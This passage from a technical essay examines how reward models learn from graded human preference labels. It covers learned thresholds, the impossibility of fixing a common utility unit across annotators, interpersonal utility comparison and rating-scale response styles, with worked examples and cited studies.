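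An example in the wrong interval works against this growth. If the reward difference for that pair were 1, the loss would be 1.31, and multiplying the rewards and thresholds by ten would raise it to 10. The theorem therefore requires perfectly ordered training data, but the thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training anyway. The researchers stopped the growth by adding λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and dataset, and a λ of 1 produced slightly smaller rewards than a λ of 0.1. The size of a reward therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of λ, even when the thresholds are learned.

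The researchers compared these methods with three hand-set losses on three language models of seven or eight billion parameters. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle errors and differences in style. Two datasets, three language models and two benchmarks make twelve settings. The table averages the published scores.

| Loss | RewardBench, average of six | RM-Bench, average of six | Settings won, of twelve |
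|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Learned thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |

The symmetric version is the best single choice, averaging a little under two points more than the scaled loss. But a hand-set loss won in four settings. With Mistral-7B trained on HelpSteer3, the simple margin loss beat the symmetric version by 1.9 points on RM-Bench, and the scaled loss beat it by 0.7 on RewardBench. With Zephyr-7B and HelpSteer2, the symmetric version tied for last on RewardBench. The asymmetric version did worse on average than the margin and scaled losses, so learning the thresholds doesn't guarantee an improvement. Each result comes from a single random seed, so gaps of one or two points are hard to interpret.

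Afsharrad and colleagues also compare the symmetric version with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The symmetric version made 282 errors on RewardBench and the Bradley-Terry model made 433, a clear improvement. They also emphasise that the average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs was 0.50 for the symmetric version, down from 3.83 for the Bradley-Terry model. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models' rewards have different units. The penalty on thresholds keeps the symmetric version's rewards small, and the Bradley-Terry model has no similar constraint. The largest errors shrank by about the same factor as the average, from 20 to 2.5. Dividing all of the Bradley-Terry model's rewards by eight would have produced nearly the same fall without changing any rankings.

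### Predicting the label itself

A model with thresholds can also predict which label an annotator will give, so it can be tested on more than the direction of the preference. On HelpSteer3's validation data, the symmetric version predicted about 55% of labels exactly and 85% to within one level. On a HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, it predicted 29.7% exactly and 72.5% to within one level, compared with 60.2% and 95.7% on its training pairs. Random guessing among seven labels would be exactly right 14% of the time.

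The researchers then asked whether a developer could train a reward model with a hand-set loss and add the thresholds afterwards. On the same test set, the best of these models predicted 16.1% of labels exactly, and two of the three did worse than random guessing. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn rewards and thresholds together. But they fitted the added thresholds on the reward models' training pairs. Reward differences may be larger on those pairs than on new ones, so fitting the thresholds on new pairs would have been a fairer test.

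These figures show that the model learned something about how annotators in general use the labels, but not that any two annotators use them alike. If half the annotators used "much better" often and half used it rarely, the best shared thresholds would lie between those that fit each group and could still predict most labels to within one level.

### What the shifted-label test shows

One experiment seems to address differences between annotators directly. To simulate annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted training labels by one level and retrained the symmetric version. With a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the labels shifted, the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias.

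However, each selected label was equally likely to move up or down, so overstatement and understatement largely cancelled out instead of creating a systematic bias. The changes also never reversed a preference. A label of 1, for "A slightly better", became 0 or 2, and only labels of 0 could gain a direction. RewardBench and RM-Bench test only which response gets the higher reward, and the changed labels kept most of the information about that. When the researchers instead replaced every label with a random one, which destroys the information about direction, the RewardBench average fell to 53.2.

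Shared thresholds can correct for a bias that all annotators have. If they all start writing "much better" where they used to write "better", the threshold for "much better" falls to where the threshold for "better" used to be, and the rewards stay the same.

A reward model can't learn what each label means when annotators use the labels differently. Suppose Ann and Ben care equally and have noise of 1, but Ann writes "much better" for perceived differences above 1 and Ben only for those above 3. For weaker preferences, both write "slightly better". They label different prompts, and the true reward difference is 2 on all of them. Both pick the better response 88% of the time, but Ann calls it "much better" in 73% of her answers and Ben in 27% of his.

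Fitting the symmetric model to all these answers puts the shared threshold at about 2.1. With the same threshold for both annotators, the model can fit the top label being common on Ann's prompts and rare on Ben's only by changing the rewards. It estimates a reward difference of 3.0 on Ann's prompts and 1.4 on Ben's, although both should be 2. A difference in wording has therefore become a difference in reward, even though the model learned its thresholds from the data. Under the penalised objective with β = 1, training would multiply the odds of the better response by about 20 on Ann's prompts and by 4 on Ben's.

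### Separate thresholds for each annotator

The natural repair is to give Ann and Ben their own thresholds. A general model also lets them differ in noise and in how much they care. For each annotator, let

P(label k or lower) = σ((t_k − a × d) / τ).

Here d is the reward difference on a shared scale, and the slope a converts it into the annotator's own utility. A slope of 2 means an annotator cares twice as much about every difference as someone with a slope of 1. The annotator's thresholds are t_k, and the noise is τ.

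If we multiply one annotator's slope, thresholds and noise by the same positive number c, the fraction becomes (c t_k − c a d) / (c τ), and c cancels. Each label's probability is a difference between two such terms, so it stays the same for any pair of responses. We therefore can't determine c from this annotator's labels, however many we collect. The argument doesn't require the logistic function or a shared reward, so it also holds if each annotator has entirely separate utilities.

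Choices determine only the ratio of the slope to the noise, and labels determine only the ratio of each threshold to the noise. A more detailed scale doesn't help separate these quantities, because each extra label adds one ratio and one unknown threshold.

Ann and Ben show what this means in practice. Ann has a slope of 1, a threshold of 1 for "much better" and noise of 1. At least two explanations fit Ben's answers:

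- Ben cares as much as Ann and reserves the words "much better" for large differences. His slope is 1, his threshold is 3 and his noise is 1.
- Ben cares a third as much as Ann and uses the words exactly as she does. His slope is 1/3, his threshold is 1 and his noise is 1/3.

| Reward difference | Ann or Ben picks A | Ann says "A much better" | Ben says it, if he reserves the words | Ben says it, if he cares a third as much |
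|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 73% | 73% |

The last two columns are identical, and would be at any other reward difference, but the two explanations can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose Ann prefers response X to response Y by 1, while Ben picks Y over X 88% of the time and calls it "much better" 27% of the time. If Ben reserves strong words, he prefers Y by 2, and the sum of their preferences favours Y by 1. If he instead cares a third as much, he prefers Y by 2/3, and the sum favours X by 1/3.

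### How existing models set the unit

A statistical program needs definite numbers, so researchers modelling several annotators have to fix something in advance. Many fix the thresholds. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, modelled five-point judgments of how relevant a web page is to a search. They gave each annotator a separate noise level but set everyone's thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. They considered learning thresholds for each annotator and noted that this would leave the scale of the true values undetermined. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (2024) also gives all raters the same thresholds and fixes two of them beforehand, a common practice in comparisons between groups.

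Shared thresholds are easier to defend for web relevance than for preferences. Lakshminarayanan and Teh assume that each page has one true relevance, so they don't need to ask who cares more about it. For Ann and Ben, assuming shared thresholds would mean that Ben cares a third as much as Ann, while assuming equal noise would mean that he cares equally. Either result would look like an estimate, although it came from the assumption.

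*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how thresholds set the unit of a reward scale. Its reward model gives each response an average reward r and a spread s, which represents uncertainty or disagreement about the response. As with utilities and noise, choices alone don't determine the unit of r and s. The paper therefore adds two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one, and proves that these labels determine both r and s.

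Suppose a response passes the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. If its quality is normally distributed, its average is at the high threshold and one spread above the low one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, the average and spread are both 1. If the thresholds are 0 and 3, the same percentages make them both 3. The numbers assigned to the thresholds alone determine the unit. In the experiments, external reward models and language-model judges supplied scores, and the researchers cut each set of scores at two fixed points, so the same thresholds applied to every response. If human annotators had personal thresholds, each would give the response an average and a spread in their own unit.

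Known margins can sometimes fix a unit too. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) let the noise vary by prompt and examine when margins allow noise to be separated from reward. They subtract a margin from each reward difference and divide the result by the prompt's noise. Suppose A beats B with a margin of 1, B beats C with a margin of 1 and A beats C with a margin of 2. These margins are the differences between fixed numbers, 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so changing the rewards can offset any change in the noise. If the last margin is 3 instead, no such numbers exist, and the noise can be recovered.

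Such sets of comparisons are very rare. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, none of the 6,765 HelpSteer2 prompts in their training data met the condition, and only 12 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts did. The theorem also assumes that the margins are known in units of reward, and that the exact result of the division is available, which labels don't provide. For Ann and Ben, someone would first have to know how much reward each of them means by "much better". Khorasani and colleagues point out that if the spacing of thresholds could vary freely between prompts, it could account for any change in a prompt's noise. The same algebra applies when spacing and noise vary between annotators instead of prompts.

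Their training method still works well. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one version beat ordinary DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, with ties counted as half and another reward model as the judge. They don't claim that the fitted scale measures annotators' noise, because a scale that improves training may also reflect difficult tasks or errors in the auxiliary models used to estimate it.

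### Models with personal thresholds

Recommender systems have used personal thresholds for years because people differ in how they give out stars. In *Matchbox*, Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2009) tested them on MovieLens, which has about a million ratings of 3,952 films by 6,040 users. Their model predicts a hidden score for each user and film, then converts it to a rating from 1 to 5 using that user's thresholds.

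The thresholds greatly improved the predictions. Even the simplest version of the model, which used general characteristics of the user and film but not how particular tastes matched particular films, beat an earlier method whose predictions were off by 0.69 stars on average. Stern and colleagues explain the gain by showing how four randomly chosen users distributed their ratings. One never gave a 5, while two others gave 5 more often than any other rating. Each user relied mainly on a few levels, so knowing which levels a person uses makes their next rating much easier to predict.

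This success is weak evidence about whether users share a common unit. A user who never gives a 5 may have a strict standard or may enjoy films less, and the prediction is the same in both cases. *Matchbox* assumes a common unit by assigning one noise level to all users. Koren and Sill's *Collaborative Filtering on Ordinal User Feedback* also treats ratings as ordered categories and allows each user a different internal scale. A recommender system doesn't need to establish whether users share a unit because it only has to rank films for one user at a time, whereas a reward model that represents many people has to combine their preferences.

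In *Thresholds and Intransitivities in Pairwise Judgments*, Böckenholt (2001) developed a model for analysing inconsistent answers in pairwise comparisons where people could also say they were indifferent or undecided. The model is multilevel, which means it allows for differences between individuals.

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits a Bradley-Terry model to a dataset of mental-health questions annotated by clinicians, some of whom may apply stricter criteria than others. The model gives each annotator an offset between −3 and 3 and a slope between 0.5 and 2, with a penalty that discourages extreme values within those limits. The limits keep the estimates stable, but they rule out a slope of one third, which would fit Ben if he cared a third as much as Ann. The paper uses the offsets and slopes only to reduce noise while fitting the model and leaves them out of the final preference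 probabilities.

Learning personal thresholds also takes a lot of data, even when people agree about everything else. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study users who all rank the items identically but have different, unknown thresholds for giving a positive rating. They prove that a nearly perfect ranking of n items requires a number of users proportional to n², so ten times as many items need a hundred times as many users. With direct comparisons, a number of questions proportional to n log n is enough. Varied thresholds help, because a strict user separates the best items and a lenient one separates the worst, but so many users are needed because the ratings must also reveal who is strict and who is lenient.

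### What labels reveal about one person

The missing unit doesn't affect the relative sizes of one person's preferences. Graded labels help estimate these ratios, especially for strong preferences, where choices alone provide little information. Suppose an annotator's preference has a strength of 7 for one pair of responses and 10 for another, with noise of 1. The annotator picks the better response more than 99.9% of the time in both pairs, so a developer would need thousands of repeated choices to tell the two strengths apart. If the annotator's threshold for "much better" is 8, they use that label 27% of the time for the first pair and 88% for the second.

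There is some direct evidence that people's labels contain this kind of information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers on a five-point scale, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Their choices were less consistent for pairs they had first marked "slightly better" than for those marked "much better", and the researchers then tested models only on the "much better" pairs. The sample is small, but this pattern is what we'd expect if a person uses stronger labels for larger differences relative to noise.

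Khorasani and colleagues found a related pattern across annotators in HelpSteer3. They held out one annotator's judgment of a pair and, where all the others preferred the same response, checked whether the held-out annotator agreed. Agreement was 96.4% when the others' average strength was at most 1.5 on the three-point scale, and 100% when it was higher. The 100% figure may come from the way the dataset was cleaned. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues removed pairs whose labels spanned more than two points. If HelpSteer3 was cleaned the same way, a label of 2 or 3 could never appear beside a vote for the other response. Khorasani and colleagues add that the result can't distinguish a larger reward difference from a larger difference relative to noise.

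Even within one person, the ratios are reliable only if thresholds and noise stay the same from one prompt to the next. Stern and colleagues say that people who have just given several high ratings commonly become more likely to give another, so their model lets each user's thresholds drift over time. An annotator's thresholds could drift in the same way over hundreds of comparisons, and "much better" would then stand for a different utility difference on the last day than on the first.

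## What would make one person's strong preference comparable with another's?

Each annotator's strength labels are consistent with any choice of unit for that annotator's reward scale, so comparing Ann's strong preference with Ben's requires an assumption that can't be derived from the labels. Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. A developer who adds rewards across annotators needs only a common unit, which means comparing Ann's gain from a response with Ben's loss, but not how happy the two are overall.

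### Three totals from the same ratings

Suppose Ann rates three responses, X, Y and Z, at 100, 60 and 0, and Ben rates them at 50, 60 and 40. When they rate the same responses again, Ann's ratings typically move by 10 points and Ben's by 5. To find the response with the highest total, a developer could add the raw ratings. Or they could first rescale each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, or divide them by the amount that person's ratings typically move.

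| Adjustment | Ann's X, Y, Z | Ben's X, Y, Z | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 60, 0 | 50, 60, 40 | 150 | 120 |
| Each range set to 0–1 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Divided by re-rating noise | 10, 6, 0 | 10, 12, 8 | 20 | 18 |

X wins in the first and third rows, and Y wins in the second. The adjustments don't change either person's ranking, only how much one of Ben's points counts relative to one of Ann's. It counts the same in the first row, five times as much in the second and twice as much in the third. Ann prefers X by 40 points and Ben prefers Y by 10, so Y wins exactly when each of Ben's points counts for more than four of Ann's.

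A developer can check the ratings, the ranges and the re-rating noise by collecting more data. It is an ethical choice to count everyone's full range equally, or to count a step the size of each person's noise equally. The raw totals assume that a point stands for the same benefit to both people, which is a factual claim but hard to test. Adding the benefits together is a further ethical choice, since whoever decides for the group could instead give priority to the person who would end up worst off.

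### The same words mean the same thing

Strong preferences would be easiest to compare if "significantly better", or a gap of 40 points, meant the same whoever reported it. People learn such expressions from one another, and annotation guidelines can define them further. Narens and Luce (1983) describe how two people who get to know each other increasingly agree about whose preference is stronger. They suspect that this is the main reason people believe in interpersonal comparisons, but they argue that the inference is probably faulty. The two people might, for instance, have settled on the same convention for resolving disputes. Most annotators never meet, so they don't have even this kind of agreement.

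Giving annotators the same scale doesn't make their ratings comparable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, analysed the usual way of comparing text generators, in which annotators rate outputs and researchers average the scores. They treat each rating as an estimate of the annotator's utility. Averaging one person's ratings makes sense if that person prefers whichever system has the higher expected utility. Averaging across people also requires their ratings to share a unit, but on a scale from 0 to 100, they point out, one annotator may stay between 0 and 10 while another stays between 90 and 100.

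As with regression on ratings, a difference in level cancels out when both annotators rate the same responses, but a difference in spread doesn't. If people's spread is unrelated to what they prefer, the average rating difference in a large group equals the average spread multiplied by the average true difference, so it favours the correct response. But in a population of people like Ann and people like Ben, those who prefer X also spread their ratings more widely, so recruiting more of both wouldn't remove the bias.

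Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also show that averaging rounded ratings can reverse a preference, even for a single annotator. Suppose Ann's utility for a story runs from 0 to 5, and she reports it by rounding up to the next whole number. Every story from system P is worth 2.9 to her. Half of system Q's stories are worth 2.1 and the other half 3.1, for an average of 2.6. She prefers P, but her ratings average 3 for P and 3.5 for Q.

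Rounding adds 0.1 to each of P's stories and 0.9 to each of Q's, and this difference of 0.8 outweighs P's real lead of 0.3. Rounding up never adds a full point, so a reversal can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that gaps this small are common because new systems are often only slightly better than old ones. They recommend continuous scales, which would remove the rounding but leave the problem of the unit.

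In one experiment, 90 crowdworkers judged stories written by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3. The researchers expected five results, for example that workers would prefer each model to the next smaller one. Five-point ratings produced two of these results, while all five appeared when workers instead estimated the percentage chance that one system was the better writer. The experiment provides little evidence about whether different workers' answers are comparable, because each worker rated stories from every source, so a worker's general strictness cancelled out. The percentage question also doesn't measure strength, since someone who is 90% sure of a slight preference gives the same answer as someone who is 90% sure of a strong one.

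### Everyone's best and worst count equally

A developer could instead fix both ends of everyone's scale. Boutilier (2003) studied software that makes decisions for a user without knowing the user's exact utilities. Such software can average over the possible utility functions, but the result depends on how each function is written down. A condition called extremum equivalence removes this dependence. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define it, everyone must agree on which outcome is best, which is worst, and what number each of the two gets.

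Ethayarajh and Jurafsky apply the condition to groups of annotators. They suggest that a developer might satisfy it in machine translation by showing everyone a correct and an incorrect translation to mark the ends of the scale. They think it can't be satisfied for chat or stories, because good answers are too varied. Ann and Ben don't satisfy it either. They agree that Z is worst, but Ann thinks X is best and Ben thinks Y is. Setting both ranges to 0–1 makes the numbers equal, but the condition also requires Ann and Ben to agree on which responses are best and worst.

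The ethical case for equal ranges is that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a stronger claim in 1995, as summarised in the forum post *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*. He argued that if each person's utilities have a top and a bottom, the only correct way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied is to set each person's top to 1 and bottom to 0. Without a top and a bottom, the distance above and below any option would be infinite for both people.

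Hausman considered the rule unfair and did not recommend it. He concluded that well-being can't consist in satisfying preferences, because the only way to compare satisfaction gives unacceptable answers. Weintraub (1996) replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail, and that his reasoning could equally undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people.

In annotation, equal ranges are unfair when one user's health depends on getting the right answer to a medical question and another user is only curious about it, because they give the two the same influence. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts that the economist Lionel Robbins thought comparisons could rest on the assumption that all people have an equal capacity for satisfaction in similar circumstances. He granted that this was an ethical assumption that economics couldn't establish. Even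 if we accept it, it doesn't justify equal ranges here, because the two users' circumstances differ.

The result of the equal-range rule also depends on which responses are available. If a fourth response, W, is added and both Ann and Ben rate it at 0, Ann's range stays at 100, but Ben's grows from 20 to 60, so his scores for X and Y become 0.83 and 1. X now wins by 1.83 to 1.6, although nobody wanted W. A defender of the rule could measure each range over everything a person might experience, so that one more bad response would hardly matter. The developer would then need to know where X and Y fall in that wider range for Ann, and her ratings of these responses don't show that.

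Gerasimou (2026), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, compares people by where an improvement ranks among each person's own possible improvements, without scaling their values to the same range. In his example, two football fans both prefer match 1 to match 2 and match 2 to match 3. The first values the tickets at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, and the second at $100, $40 and $20. Adding values gives the match 1 ticket to the first fan, because moving up from match 2 is worth $500 to the first fan and $60 to the second. But $500 is the smallest of the first fan's three possible improvements, while $60 is the second fan's middle one, so Gerasimou's criterion gives the ticket to the second fan. He presents the comparison as an assumption about how to interpret rankings and takes no position on whether it or adding is better when numerical values are available.

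### The smallest noticeable difference counts equally

Another candidate for the unit comes from the limits of perception. Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest increase that a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75%. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting just-noticeable increments of pleasure equally for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, defend the idea using a model in which a person prefers x to y only if

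u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is the person's threshold for noticing. Few people could tell coffee with one grain of sugar from coffee with two, but enough grains make a difference that anyone can taste. Counting thresholds gives each person's utilities a natural step, which doesn't depend on the numbers a developer assigns.

This often matches ordinary moral judgment. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between the parking space and the door, while another driver doesn't, so giving the disabled driver the closer space produces more noticeable benefit. Argenziano and Gilboa derive the rule from an axiom they call Consistency: if only one person's outcome changes, society prefers the change if and only if that person does. If Ann's outcome improves by exactly one threshold while Ben's stays the same, the change is therefore exactly at society's threshold. The same is true when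 only Ben's outcome improves by one threshold, so a one-threshold improvement must add the same amount to the social total whoever receives it. The social total is then the sum of each person's utility divided by that person's δ.

The ethical half of the axiom requires society to ignore any change the affected person can't notice. Without it, a planner could count Ben's steps double and still respect every preference he expresses. The axiom also concerns changes that affect one person at a time, so it suits personalised responses better than a single response that Ann and Ben must share.

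The noise τ in the Bradley-Terry model is nearly the same unit as the just-noticeable difference. A person with noise τ picks the better response 75% of the time when the utility difference is τ log 3, or about 1.10τ, so dividing utilities by the just-noticeable difference is the same as dividing them by the noise, apart from a factor of 1.10 that applies to everyone. A developer who fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person and adds the rewards therefore counts everyone's noticeable differences equally, perhaps without intending to. Gölz and colleagues make a similar assumption when they give every user the same noise. Dividing by re-rating noise, as in the last row of the table above, applies the idea to ratings.

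Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge an awkward case in which two people must divide a bottle of fine wine and a bottle of ordinary wine. A connoisseur notices many differences between them and a layperson notices few, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle, even if the connoisseur developed that taste by being rich enough to drink good wine. They reply that the layperson's taste could develop too. If the model includes later periods, it can be worth giving the layperson some of the good wine now so that both people appreciate it in future, but this doesn't help anyone whose taste won't develop.

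A similar difficulty arises with annotators, whose choices can be consistent because they know the subject well or because they feel strongly. A mathematician with nothing at stake may spot the flaw in a proof every time, while a student whose grade depends on the proof wavers. Aouad and colleagues describe users whose choices hardly vary as those who care most, or who have the most informed opinion. Giving every noticeable difference the same weight treats these two kinds of user alike.

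Attention can also change the noise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators whose log odds of choosing one response over another shrink toward zero when they pay less attention. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 1. With full attention, the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −2 for C over A, which sum to zero. If the annotator pays half as much attention to the last pair, its log odds become −1 and the sum becomes 1. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry reward can fit the log odds exactly only if every such cycle sums to zero, so a developer could detect attention that varies between pairs in this way. But if the annotator pays half as much attention to every pair, all the sums stay at zero, and the developer can't distinguish this annotator from one who pays full attention but cares half as much.

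*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that even for one person, choice rates can badly misstate how much an improvement matters. An annotator might reject a spelling mistake and a dangerous drug dose equally reliably, and the Bradley-Terry model would then treat fixing either one as an equally large improvement. In the paper's experiments, Bradley-Terry rewards also predicted annotators' direct graded answers poorly. This shows that the two measures disagree, but not which is closer to what people care about.

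### Utilities share an outside good

Ann and Ben could also measure their preferences against something else that both of them value, such as waiting time. Suppose Ann would wait up to four extra minutes to get X instead of Y, and Ben would wait up to six to get Y instead of X. Measured in minutes, Y wins by two. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, develop a general theory of such units. They describe a good by a rule φ_t that adds t units of it to any outcome. Utilities are comparable if, for every person and every outcome x,

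u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t.

A good works as a unit only if each person prefers more of it to less, and adding the same amount to two outcomes never changes which one the person prefers. The second condition could fail for waiting if having already waited an hour changed whether Ben preferred X or Y. A developer can test both conditions.

Caradonna and Raines then prove that a planner who compares people only in the shared unit has to add up their utilities, provided the planner also treats people alike, follows their preferences when they agree, and ranks two outcomes using only people's utilities for those two. These principles are ethical choices, and so is the choice of good when more than one would work.

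Ann and Ben have several such goods available even without waiting time. Suppose their ratings also describe how they choose between gambles. Both prefer X to Z, so we can use one percentage point of probability shifted from Z to X as the unit. A full shift of 100 percentage points is worth 100 rating points to Ann and 10 to Ben. Ann's 40-point preference for X over Y therefore equals 40 percentage points, Ben's 10-point preference for Y over X equals 100, and Y wins. If the unit is instead probability shifted from Z to Y, a full shift is worth 60 rating points to Ann and 20 to Ben. Ann's preference then equals 67 percentage points and Ben's 50, so X wins. Both units meet Caradonna and Raines's conditions.

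The same theory also covers the case where everyone's utilities have the same range. This happens when everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes in a set of gambles and the unit is probability shifted from the worst prize to the best. With another valid unit, the planner multiplies people's gains over the worst prize instead of adding them. Long-standing disputes about how to combine preferences therefore become disputes about which unit to use.

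Sometimes no common unit exists. If X and Y were the only options, every shift of probability between them would please one person and hurt the other, so Ann and Ben would need some other good to compare against. Measuring everyone in money, the obvious candidate, doesn't guarantee a common unit in this sense. In one of Caradonna and Raines's examples, which compares two tax reforms, adding up households' utilities in money selects a different reform than adding them up in a valid shared unit. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their units capture how strongly anyone feels. An extra minute of waiting may trouble Ann far more than it troubles Ben, and counting minutes equally ignores that difference.

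### The planner chooses the weights openly

If no fact settles the unit, the planner can choose the weights and publish them. Halpern and colleagues favour this kind of openness. They argue that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, can make the handling of disagreement explicit. A developer could pick whatever weights produce the result it wants, so it would help to fix them before seeing any ratings. Leaving the weights unstated doesn't avoid the problem, because adding up the points in the table already weights Ben's against Ann's.

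The planner may not need an exact weight. Y is the better choice only if each of Ben's points counts for more than four of Ann's, so a planner who is sure that the right weight is between one half and three can choose X.

Other researchers try to avoid comparing preference strengths. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) notes that utilities have no universal scale, so it combines people's preferences using voting and fairness rules that rely on rankings. Changing the unit of someone's utility then doesn't affect the outcome. But if Ann votes for X and Ben votes for Y, they tie, however strong their preferences are.

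Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, provide a foundation for judging a policy by the median gain instead of the average. They combine people's probabilities of choosing each option, and require that society choose A more often than B if everyone would. The planner then doesn't have to compare how strongly people feel. But the median counts a change as an improvement even if 70% of people gain slightly and 30% lose heavily, and ignoring the size of those losses is also an ethical choice.

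Aouad and colleagues keep average utility as the goal but don't try to measure each person's strength of preference. Their sign estimator trains a reward model to match the majority's choice on as many pairs as possible. They prove that the majority's choice also has the higher average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average and everyone has the same noise. In simulations with users modelled on real people, the method disagreed with the population's true preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard reward learning.

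However, whether the spread is symmetric depends on each person's unit. Suppose three people prefer option 1 to option 0 by −1, 1 and 3. These values are symmetric around their average of 1, and the majority correctly favours option 1. If the first person's unit should have been five times as large, the values become −5, 1 and 3. The majority still favours option 1, but the average is now negative, which means option 0 is better on average.

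## How differently do people use the same response scale?

Whatever unit a developer chooses, each annotator has to turn their judgments into labels or numbers. Survey researchers call a person's habit in doing this a response style if it appears regardless of what the question is about. Some people tend to agree with any statement. Others favour the ends of a scale (an extreme style), its middle (a midpoint style) or a few round numbers such as 0, 50 and 100. People who grade work also differ in severity, with severe raters scoring everything low and lenient raters scoring everything high.

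A habit of agreeing affects answers to statements such as "the response was well written", but not choices between two responses. The other habits all affect ratings. In the table below, six people judge three responses identically, at 30, 60 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and differ only in how they report those judgments.

| Style | What the person does | Ratings | Second over first | Third over second |
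|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reports the judgment | 30, 60, 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Extreme | Doubles the distance from 50, up to the end of the scale | 10, 70, 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Midpoint | Halves the distance from 50 | 40, 55, 65 | 15 | 10 |
| Focal | Picks the nearest of 0, 50 and 100 | 50, 50, 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Severe | Subtracts 20 | 10, 40, 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Lenient | Adds 20 | 50, 80, 100 | 30 | 20 |

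Severity and leniency leave the gaps between ratings unchanged until ratings reach the end of the scale, while the extreme style stretches the gaps and the midpoint style shrinks them. Focal answers distort the gaps more, because they erase the larger of the two real differences and turn the smaller one into half the scale.

Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, shows that some people asked to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 consider only the focal answers 0, 5 and 10. This is more common among people with less education and, to a lesser extent, lower incomes, probably because they find the numbers harder to use. It can put people in the wrong order. Someone who uses only focal answers and whose satisfaction is really 8 will answer 10, and will look more satisfied than someone at 9 who uses the whole scale. This may explain an earlier finding that people who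 answered 10 were older, poorer and less educated than those who answered 9.

Barrington-Leigh corrects for the habit of giving focal answers with a statistical model that treats a sample as a mixture of people who use every number and people who use only three. The correction overturned some puzzling results, including an apparent loss of satisfaction from schooling beyond primary level. This correction is possible because focal answers create visible spikes in the distribution. Severity doesn't create such spikes, and a severe rater's scores look just like those of someone who saw worse responses.

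Evidence of differences between countries is less clear. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues note in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* that French respondents report surprisingly low life satisfaction, and that some researchers suspect they use the scale differently. But Barrington-Leigh notes that researchers have had limited success finding cultural or linguistic differences in how people interpret the question or express their answers. Other researchers have asked respondents to rate short descriptions of fictional people and used the answers to correct for scale use. Samuelsson and colleagues conclude that these studies generally find imperfect comparability, but with biases usually too small to reverse the direction of an effect. This is reassuring for comparisons of group averages, but less so for comparisons of two individuals, because personal differences can be large and still cancel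 out within a group.

The way a person uses a scale can change, which makes it harder to correct for. In a long-running German survey of the same households, respondents tend to move away from the ends of the scale over time. Barrington-Leigh suggests that they become comfortable with the numbers and stop rounding. Annotators' scale use could drift for the same reason.

### Are the steps of one person's scale equal?

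Even a person with a stable rating style may not use equal steps. Moving from 3 to 4 might take a bigger improvement than moving from 7 to 8. This is separate from whether ratings are comparable between people, because Ann and Ben could share a scale with unequal steps, or each use equal steps of a different size. Llama 2's evenly spaced margins and regression on ratings both assume equal steps.

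Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested the assumption with 1,268 people in the United Kingdom and a scale from 0 to 10. They summarise any departure from equal steps as

C = (standard deviation of the step sizes) / (largest standard deviation possible).

C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the entire scale. On this scale the ten steps average 1 and their standard deviation can be at most 3, so C is that standard deviation divided by 3. C was estimated in four ways.

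| Method | How it works | C, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Half the participants rate their life satisfaction after reading a request to treat the steps as equal, and the researchers compare the two halves' answers | 0.105 (0.078 to 0.153) |
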